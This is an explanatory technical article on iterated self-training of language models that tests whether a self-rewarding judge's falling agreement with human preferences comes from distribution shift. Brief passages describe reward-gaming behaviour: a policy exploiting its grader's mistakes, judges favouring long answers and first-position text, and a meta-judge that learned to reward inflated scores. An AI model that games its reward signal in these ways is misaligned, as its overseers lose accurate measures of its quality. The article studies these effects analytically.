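# Distribution shift between model-written and human-written responses in iterated self-training

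## How does a model train on its own answers, and what is human preference data?

Self-training a language model means training it on data that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced or labelled. In iterated self-training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and trains on the graded answers, and the updated model then starts the next round. This needs few or no new human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect, but the gains usually shrink after a few rounds.

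Over those rounds, a model can become a better judge of its own answers while its agreement with human preferences stops rising. Researchers reported this in 2024 for a method called Meta-Rewarding. One proposed cause is a distribution shift, in which the model's answers drift away from the human-written answers on which people recorded their preferences. Assessing that proposal requires knowing how a preference becomes a training signal and what "human" refers to in "human preference data".

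### From preferences to a training signal

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and this holds for both people and models.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into numbers. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

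$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

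A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score. Its parameters $\phi$ come from minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. It depends only on answers in $D$, so the score of a very different kind of answer is an extrapolation.

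In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy, meaning the model in its role as writer of answers, then trains to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that $\pi$ writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,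 Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The standard method therefore already took distribution shift into account before anyone ran self-rewarding loops.

The same paper showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward function $r$, the best policy under the objective above has a closed form:

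$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the difference is all that Bradley-Terry needs. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $h_\theta(y)$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the probabilities that the two models give to answer $y$. Putting the reward expression into the reward-model loss then produces the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

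$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Each log-ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. At the start of training, both are zero and the loss on a pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training moves the chosen answer's log-ratio to $+2$ and the rejected answer's to $-3$. The term inside $\sigma$ is then 0.5, and the loss drops to about 0.47. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Lambert writes that in practice DPO often makes both answers less likely, and the freed probability may go to answers that appear in none of the pairs.

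### One round of a self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the loop that much later work modifies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on two small sets of seed data: 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and 1,630 examples of grading Open Assistant answers. They kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with the volunteers' ranking. The first judge in the loop therefore learned directly from text that people had written and ranked.

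In each round, a fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts, and the current policy samples four answers to each. The same policy then grades every answer from 0 to 5. This method is called LLM-as-a-judge, because a language model follows a written rubric and returns a grade in text. Because repeated gradings differ, the team averaged three for each answer. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt is dropped. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the model that answers and grades in the next round.

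As an example with invented scores, suppose the model writes four answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Answer A gets 4, 4 and 5 in its three gradings, for an average of 4.33. Answer B averages 3.33, answer C 2.33 and answer D 3.67. The training pair is A over C, and B and D are not used. The policy learns something about laundry if A and C differ mainly in that A rinses the stain before applying heat, but it learns a writing style if the main difference is A's headings and friendly opening. No person checks which difference it was. In the next round, all four candidates will look a little more like A.

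The rubric matters a good deal here. An answer collects points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and it earns the fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". An accurate reply in the voice of a forum post could lose points on register alone, whatever the model has learned. Open Assistant partly avoids this, since its volunteers wrote their replies in the role of an assistant. The wording of the rubric also moves the results: before any training as a judge, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under this rubric and on 26.6% under a multiple-choice one. (A figure below one half probably reflects tied scores that count as misses.)

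Yuan and colleagues ran DPO twice, first on 3,964 pairs that the model made from its own answers and then on 6,942 such pairs. This kind of loop usually resets $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the latest model each round, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in one round but not how far it can move over many rounds.

### Who wrote the answers, and who labelled them

"Human preference data" normally means that people labelled the answers, regardless of who wrote them. In many well-known datasets, a model wrote them.

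Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), for example, come from crowdworkers who chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Models wrote both responses, as a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), confirms, so a judge that scores well on HH has learned how people choose among model-written answers.

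Bai and colleagues also found a sign that authorship can matter. They tested their reward models on a comparison written entirely by people, about how US presidential elections work. The reward models strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong response over the better one, which was an admission of ignorance. The team suggested that the text was unlike anything in the training data, which contained only model-written samples. But this was their worst example, and a reward model that cannot check facts would fail on it even if a model had written the responses.

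Open Assistant's replies and rankings are both much closer to being fully human, because volunteers wrote the replies and other volunteers ranked them. But in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that 8,576 of the 161,443 messages, about 5%, are synthetic, and warn that some contributors may have used automated tools to enter text.

Two further datasets come from the forum site Reddit. In the TL;DR data, people compare summaries of posts. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), these summaries came from the current policy, its initial version, various baselines and the original human-written references, so the data mixes model-written and human-written text. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has 385,000 pairs of comments, with preferences inferred from Reddit scores instead of collected from labellers. According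 to Stanford's dataset card, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but has a higher score.

Votes are a poor substitute for careful judgement. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three families of models on SHP, and all became less helpful than their untrained baselines. They give as possible reasons that scores reward humour and visibility, and that the comments do not read like an assistant's replies. A judge may therefore do badly on SHP because of the commenters' style or the voters' taste, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

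The remaining datasets hold mostly or wholly model-written text. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated sampled model responses on five attributes. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), also uses human raters, who score responses from 0 to 4 with a guide that applies regardless of who or what wrote the response. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), models wrote all four completions for each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them.

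| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who or what ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | People, with about 5% of messages synthetic | Volunteers |
| SHP | Reddit users | Votes and posting times |
| Reddit TL;DR | Mixed: models and people | Paid labellers |
| Anthropic HH | Models | Crowdworkers |
| *HelpSteer* | Models | Annotators |
| *HelpSteer2* | Not fixed by the rating guide | Annotators |
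| *UltraFeedback* | Models | GPT-4 |

The proposed explanation concerns who wrote the responses. Results on HH or *HelpSteer* cannot test it, because humans labelled those responses but models wrote them. Results on Open Assistant can, as can results on SHP, with the reservation about votes. Of these datasets, only TL;DR has the same labellers judging human-written and model-written summaries of the same posts, so sorting its pairs by source would change the author and hold nearly everything else fixed.

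### What shifts, and which returns diminish

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. For a judge, at least three things can differ: the prompts, the answers, and the standard for preferring one answer to another. The self-training hypothesis concerns the answers. In the notation above, later rounds draw $y$ from the current policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, while a test on Open Assistant draws $y$ from what people write in reply to $x$. Switching from crowdworkers to Reddit votes also changes the standard, so a fall in accuracy after such a switch is weak evidence about the effect of authorship.

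In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy if the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from the same family of models. In the self-rewarding loop, the pairs are on-policy when a round of DPO begins and become slightly off-policy as the weights change, until the next round replaces them. Human-written answers are always off-policy, but so are answers from GPT-4 or last year's model. A judge that gets worse on human-written text may therefore be getting worse on human writing in particular, or on any text that its own policy would be unlikely to produce.

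"Diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. It often refers to the policy's win rate, which is how often an evaluator prefers its answers to those of a fixed opponent. Yuan and colleagues report win rates of 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% for their three successive models against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as evaluator, so the gains had barely begun to shrink. Win rate can also plateau without repeated rounds of training. Banerjee and colleagues trained on growing amounts of synthetic data from one fixed generator, and most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of data.

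Gains in the judge's accuracy, the share of pairs on which its ranking matches a reference ranking, can also shrink. On held-out Open Assistant data, accuracy in the same three models rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7%. The share of answers with a perfect score that people also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. The evaluation set has 541 examples, so changes of a point or two are close to what chance alone could produce.

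A judge can't realistically match human preferences 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summaries. A judge above 80% may have little room to improve, although the limit may be higher on Open Assistant, which removes some of the noise by merging several people's rankings into one.

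The judge's accuracy also depends on which answers it ranks. The reference ranking may cover the policy's own recent outputs, with the ranking usually supplied by a stronger model, or it may cover human preference data. Transfer is the extent to which gains on self-generated data also appear on human preference data. Win rate cannot measure transfer because it can be computed without any human-written answers.

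## Where does the claim come from, and what was measured?

The distribution-shift explanation comes from one sentence in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a July 2024 preprint by Tianhao Wu, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta, Berkeley and New York University. Their model's agreement with human rankings had risen and then slipped back, which they said was "likely due to a distribution shift in the model-generated responses" relative to human ones. They ran no experiment to test this. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the tables but removed the sentence when they published the paper at a conference sixteen months later.

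### A judge for the judge

The self-rewarding loop improves a model's grading only as a side effect. Wu and colleagues argued that if the grading doesn't improve, the answers will soon stop improving, or the model will learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. They therefore trained the grading too, using the model's own feedback.

One model plays three roles. As the actor (the paper's term for the policy), it writes answers. As the judge, it grades each answer with the same five-point rubric as before. As the meta-judge, it picks the more accurate of two gradings it gave the same answer.

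The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Before the first round, they fine-tuned it on the human-ranked Open Assistant examples that Yuan and colleagues had used. This fine-tuning used a hundredth of the learning rate of the later rounds, and agreement with human rankings rose only from 62.8% to 63.2%, so nearly all of the judge's initial agreement with people came from Meta's earlier training.

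Each round used 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 that an older Llama model had written. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded every answer eleven times, and the team averaged the grades. Judges tend to favour long answers, so simply pairing the best-scoring answer with the worst makes answers longer every round. To prevent this, the team treated all answers near the top score as equally good and chose the shortest of them. They rejected the longest of the answers near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of these tiers, with the top tier covering scores in the range

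$$\big[(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big]$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the best and worst average scores for that prompt. Suppose they are 4.8 and 3.8, and $\rho = 0.32$. The top tier then starts at 4.48, and a short answer with 4.5 would beat a long one with 4.8.

The judge's training pairs consist of gradings instead of answers. For each prompt, the team took the answer whose eleven grades varied most, and the meta-judge compared its gradings two at a time. It judged each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. Wins from the favoured position also counted for less. If the grading shown first won 60% of the time, a win for the first grading counted 0.4 and a win for the second counted 0.6. The team then fitted a score to each grading with the same logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for answers. The highest-scoring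 grading became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, unless the chosen grading was too long.

In rounds 1 and 2, the team ran DPO on pairs of answers and pairs of gradings. In rounds 3 and 4, they used only the pairs of answers, so direct training of the judge ended after round 2. For comparison, they ran a self-rewarding baseline that had the same length control but no meta-judge, and that never trained the judge on pairs of gradings.

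### The answers kept improving and the judge peaked early

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, rose from 22.9% for the seed model, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 39.4% after four rounds. The initial fine-tuning had already raised it to 25.5%, so the rounds themselves added 13.9 percentage points.

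Meta-Rewarding reached 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4% over four rounds, and the fourth round added more than the first. The baseline reached 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, and had almost stopped improving by the fourth round. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, Meta-Rewarding scored 25.1%, 27.4%, 27.6% and 29.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The policy's returns had not clearly diminished on either benchmark, and the pattern that distribution shift was meant to explain appeared in the judge.

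The team tested the judge against people using 190 held-out Open Assistant prompts with 580 human-written answers that volunteers had ranked. They counted how often the judge's average scores put two answers in the same order as the human ranking, with half credit for a tie. They also reported agreement with ties removed.

They also tested the judge against GPT-4 on answers written by the seed model. In one version, every judge ranked the same 170 pairs, for which GPT-4 had already chosen the better answer. In the other, each judge graded seven answers to a prompt and picked the best and worst, and GPT-4 then compared those two.

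| Judge | Human rankings, ties count half | Human rankings, ties removed | GPT-4, pairs the judge picked, ties removed | GPT-4, 170 fixed pairs, ties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 62.8% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| After initial fine-tuning | 63.2% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 51.8% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 57.7% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 66.6% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 56.6% |
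| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 63.0% | 64.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, round 1 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, round 2 | 64.1% | 67.2% | 60.0% | 53.4% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, round 3 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 72.7% | 55.9% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, round 4 | 61.5% | 62.2% | 78.4% | 53.1% |

The judge's agreement with people peaked at 66.6% in round 2 and then fell to 63.0%, almost exactly the seed model's level. Over the same rounds, its agreement with GPT-4 on the pairs that the judge picked kept rising. These results suggest that the judge was getting better on model-written text and worse on human-written text. Disagreement among the volunteers probably doesn't explain the stall, since Yuan and colleagues' much larger model had scored far higher on other held-out Open Assistant data.

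### How large is the fall?

The 580 answers to 190 prompts must form at least 600 pairs, and the human agreement percentages, with and without ties, all fit a total of 640. If there were 640 pairs, the final Meta-Rewarding judge (round 4) received credit for 403, the seed model for 402, and the round 2 judge for 426.5. The drop from round 2 to round 4 is therefore 23.5 pairs.

The two columns also reveal how many ties there were. In round 1, the judge gave equal scores to both answers in about 227 of the 640 pairs, which accounts for most of that round's dip to 57.7%. The other rounds had far fewer ties:

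| Meta-Rewarding judge | Same order as people | Opposite order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 397 | 184 | 59 |
| Round 4 | 363 | 197 | 80 |

The later judge gave 34 fewer correct verdicts than the earlier one, with 21 more ties and 13 more errors. It contradicted people only slightly more often, and most of its lost agreement came from calling ties.

Chance could produce differences of about this size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that it could have contained. If a judge agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of that share is

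$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.666 \times 0.334}{640}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. (Half credit for ties makes the true error slightly smaller.) For the difference between two such figures, treated as independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 2.7$ points. The fall of 3.7 points is 1.4 times that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of about 9.

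But the two judges ranked the same pairs, so their figures are not independent. If both find the same pairs easy, much of the chance variation cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. With a correlation $r$ between their pair-by-pair results, the formula becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

At $r = 0.5$, this gives 1.9 points, which puts the fall right at the usual 5% significance threshold. A higher correlation would make the fall significant, and successive versions of one model may well be more strongly correlated. Wu and colleagues did not publish the pair-by-pair results that would settle the question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models, which would suit a comparison of all four rounds.

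Another correction works in the opposite direction. Three answers to one prompt make three pairs, and a judge that misreads the prompt may get all three wrong. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering made standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times as large on three real benchmarks. In the extreme case, where the judge gets either all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, the test has only 190 independent observations and each figure has a standard error of 3.4 points. The comparison also starts from the highest of the ten human-agreement figures, and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

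The rise from the seed model to round 2 is 3.8 points, about the same size as the fall, so a reader who dismisses the fall as noise has little reason to believe the rise is real. Without the rise, there is no lost improvement to explain. The baseline also fell between rounds 2 and 3, by 3.9 points, which is some evidence that the fall is real. Chance is less likely to produce two such drops than one, so a small real decline seems more likely than not.

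### What else changed after round 2

The decline began as soon as the team stopped training the judge. Training on answers continued to change the same weights, which can weaken a skill that is no longer trained. This would lower the judge's agreement with people even if the policy's answers had not drifted.

The baseline complicates this account because its agreement with people also fell in round 3, even though it had no judge training to stop. Training on answers alone may gradually weaken the judge in both loops. The cause could be drift away from human writing or ordinary forgetting.

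The timing also fits poorly with the shift explanation. A judge would most naturally become too specialised in model-written answers while training on gradings of those answers. That training took place in rounds 1 and 2, and the judge's agreement with people had risen by the end of it. In rounds 3 and 4, the judge changed only because it shared its weights with the policy. The explanation therefore also has to assume that learning to write in a new way makes a model worse at grading other kinds of writing. Wu and colleagues offer no evidence on that assumption.

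They didn't measure the drift either. The only relevant figure they report is the average length of an AlpacaEval answer, which rose only slightly, from 1,949 characters after round 1 to 2,003 after round 4. The length control was meant to keep length steady, so this figure doesn't show whether tone, structure or content had drifted.

Other settings also changed between rounds, so the four figures don't come from repeating one procedure. The team raised $\rho$ from 0 in round 1 to 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and to 0.4 in round 4. Each round of DPO ran for ten passes through the data, but the team kept the model from the sixth pass in round 1, the fourth in round 2 and the second in rounds 3 and 4.

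### The comparison with GPT-4

The fall in human agreement looks like a failure of transfer mainly because the GPT-4 column next to it rises. That column is weak evidence because the seed model wrote all the answers in it. Wu and colleagues reasonably chose these answers as closer to the judge's training data than human-written text, but by round 4 the policy had been through four rounds of training. Success on the seed model's answers doesn't show how well the judge handled the current policy's answers.

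GPT-4 also replaced the human labellers, so the two columns differ in both who wrote the answers and the standard used to rank them. The judge's rankings could move closer to GPT-4's and further from the volunteers' regardless of who wrote the answers. Having GPT-4 rank the 580 human-written answers would have separated the two explanations with little extra work. If the judge's agreement with GPT-4 had fallen on those answers too, authorship would be the likelier cause; if it had risen, the difference in standards would be.

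The largest problem is that each judge picked its own pairs. Suppose a judge gives nearly full marks to six answers and a 2 to the seventh, which breaks off mid-sentence. Its pair will be a decent answer and the broken one, and GPT-4 will agree with its choice. The judge scores perfectly on that prompt, even if it cannot rank the other six answers. Agreement on self-chosen pairs can therefore rise because the pairs get easier.

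The baseline had no judge training, yet its agreement on self-chosen pairs rose from 59.6% to 78.4%, almost level with Meta-Rewarding. On the 170 fixed pairs, the same judge finished at 53.1%, barely better than chance. Removing ties also makes the trend look steeper. With half credit for ties, Meta-Rewarding's agreement on self-chosen pairs rose only from 60.1% to 64.5%. The gap between the two versions of the measure implies that about half of all comparisons were ties.

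The fixed pairs make a fairer comparison because every judge was tested on the same ones. Meta-Rewarding scored 57.2%, 56.6%, 61.2% and 59.5% on them, each with a standard error of nearly 4 points because there are so few pairs. With ties removed, agreement rose by 3.0 points between rounds 2 and 4 on the fixed pairs and fell by 3.5 points on the human-written answers. The shift explanation predicts changes in these directions, but the difference between them is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the figures are independent.

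### A judge that grew generous

Wu and colleagues documented two other changes in the grading, both of which began while they were still training the judge. The meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score in 63% of cases in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences taught the judge to give high marks, and its mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. The team measured this on answers from the seed model throughout, so the rise came from more lenient grading rather than better answers.

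It also started to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues considered this useful because finer scores can separate answers of similar quality. Ties fell from about 227 in round 1 to 59 in round 2, which is consistent with that interpretation.

Second, the meta-judge increasingly preferred whichever grading came first. The first grading's share of wins rose from 44% to 68% overall, and from 48% to 88% when both gradings gave the same score. By then the meta-judge's choices depended mostly on the size of the score or, when scores were tied, on the order of presentation, and neither is much evidence of which grading is more accurate.

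Generous grading could reduce agreement with people even if the answers had not drifted. If almost every answer scores between 4.7 and 5, two human-written answers of different quality can easily receive the same average. The increase in ties between rounds 2 and 4 is consistent with this. Generous grading can't be the whole cause, because agreement also fell by 3.5 points with ties removed, and most of the known inflation came before agreement declined.

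The team's statement of limitations puts more weight on problems with scoring and position bias than on distribution shift. They write that the five-point scale often produced ties, and that answers came so close to the maximum score that further improvement was hard to detect. The judge's high marks "accelerated score saturation" and made it less able to tell answers apart, while the meta-judge's position bias persisted and "hindered further improvements" in round 3. In the preprint, they also write that the judge "showed limited improvement in evaluating non-self-generated responses", which include text by other models as well as by people. The statement gives no cause for this result.

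The conference version omits both that item and the sentence about distribution shift. Wu and colleagues gave no reason for either cut, but they shortened much of the paper, so the cuts need not mean that they had changed their minds. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of methods in which models evaluate other models' judgements, still repeats the explanation and cites Meta-Rewarding as the source.

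## Do other experiments over several rounds show the same pattern?

Other experiments show only part of the pattern. Gains usually shrink after the first round, but none of the other experiments found a judge that improved on model-written answers while getting worse on human-written ones. Several judges' agreement with people stopped rising even on model-written answers, where human authorship can't be the cause.

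### Tests on human-written answers

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop is the closest comparison, because they and the Meta-Rewarding team both tested their judges on Open Assistant's human-written answers. Over Yuan and colleagues' three models, the judge's agreement with volunteers' rankings of those answers rose by three points. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.279 to 0.331 to 0.349.

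Over the same period, the average length of the model's own answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then to 2,552. Meta-Rewarding's answers, under length control, grew by less than 3% between rounds 1 and 4. The judge improved in the loop whose answers lengthened more, although it should have worsened more than Meta-Rewarding's if drift made judges worse on human-written text. Length is only one way answers can drift, however. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as the model got better at following instructions in general, it also got better at following a grading prompt.

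They also looked at the drift more directly than Wu and colleagues did. They used t-SNE, which places similar texts near each other on a two-dimensional map, and found that the human-written seed examples overlapped well with the examples the model made for its first round of DPO. The map doesn't include the second-round examples.

These results are evidence against an early reversal, but Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of DPO, and the judges in both of Meta-Rewarding's loops peaked in round 2 and declined in round 3. Yuan and colleagues' judge also gained more from fine-tuning on graded examples from Open Assistant before the first round of DPO. Its agreement rose by 13.6 points, compared with less than half a point in Meta-Rewarding.

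Yuan and colleagues also had people judge whether the answers were improving. For 50 prompts, they compared each model's answer with that of a baseline trained only on human-written answers. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. Later models beat the baseline by wider margins. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trend on 256 prompts: the first model won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 30.9%, while the third won 62.5% and lost 9.8%. However, 50 prompts is a small sample, and both the human raters and GPT-4 may have favored longer answers.

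Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, provides another test on human-written answers. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models that label their own data. They first trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each answer in the unlabelled pairs was good. If one answer in a pair scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, they added the pair to the training set with the model's prediction as its label. When too few pairs met that condition, they switched to pairs whose two probabilities differed by at least 0.3. They stopped when those ran out too.

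They tried this with three open models on four datasets. Averaged over the models, accuracy was as follows:

| Test set | Who wrote the answers | Who or what ranked them | 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | People | Site users' votes | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Mixed: models and people | Paid labellers | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
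| Anthropic HH | Models | Crowdworkers | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| *UltraFeedback* | Models | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |

Self-training matched or nearly matched training on all the labels, and did better than it in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Huang and colleagues describe the full datasets as human-annotated, which isn't true of *UltraFeedback*.

The gain was smallest on Stack Overflow, the only dataset with purely human-written answers. This is weak evidence for the shift explanation, because the reward models had little room to improve there. With 15% of the labels, they were already within two points of the accuracy reached with all the labels, and self-training raised their accuracy above that level.

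This loop generates no new answers, so the answers can't drift. It shows that a judge trained on its own verdicts for several rounds can still come to agree more with people, even on human-written text. If Meta-Rewarding's decline is real, self-labelling alone is probably not the cause.

### Human judgements of model-written answers

West-of-N, an earlier method, improved reward models by having an initial model score a set of answers, then pairing the best with the worst. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead produced the worse answer on purpose. Another open model, Mixtral, answered 20,582 reasoning prompts from real conversations with chatbots. It then altered each prompt slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version. For example, if the original prompt asks how long a train journey takes, the altered one might ask how far the train travels. The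 second answer is fluent but answers the wrong question, so the team could treat it as worse without asking people to compare the two.

The judge compared each pair of answers up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The team kept one judgement that picked the intended answer, or dropped the pair if there was none, and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the kept judgements. Mixtral was the judge in the first round, and the latest fine-tuned Llama was the judge after that. Each round restarted from the original Llama weights, so only the training data changed between rounds.

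They tested the judge on *HelpSteer2*, RewardBench and MT-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of mostly model-written answers from 23 sources, and its builders either checked that the preferred answer was better or constructed it to be. On MT-Bench, people voted between pairs of model-written answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the previous round in brackets.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
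|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 (+8.5) | 86.0 (+2.1) | 87.5 (+1.5) | 87.7 (+0.2) | 88.3 (+0.6) |
| *HelpSteer2* | 65.5 | 68.4 (+2.9) | 69.5 (+1.1) | 70.8 (+1.3) | 71.4 (+0.6) | 71.0 (−0.4) |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 (+1.2) | 78.7 (−0.3) | 78.9 (+0.2) | 77.5 (−1.4) | 78.9 (+1.4) |

The RewardBench and MT-Bench rows resemble Meta-Rewarding's results. The judge improves steadily on RewardBench, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench barely increases. Models wrote the MT-Bench answers, so human authorship can't explain the plateau. The judge may have had little room to improve, since GPT-4 scored only 79.1% on the same test. On HelpSteer2, where human scores also set the standard, the judge gained more than five points. Whether a judge's agreement with people appears to plateau therefore depends largely on which human preferences the test uses.

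A larger set of human votes, from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), gives clearer evidence. It contains about 10,200 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. The answers come from 20 language models. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these votes to test two judges trained on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. Most pairs came from Wang and colleagues' method, and the rest were right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

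One of the judges was EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. EvalPlanner writes a plan for assessing answers to a prompt, carries it out and gives a verdict. Its developers sampled many plans and verdicts for each pair of answers, then ran two rounds of DPO, using reasoning that led to the right verdict as the chosen text. The other judge, J1, was trained in a single run of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

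| Judge | RewardBench | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a judge | 85.4% | 65.9% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 93.8% | 65.6% |
| J1 70B | 93.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained as a judge | 69.5% | 56.4% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| J1 8B | 85.7% | 60.3% |

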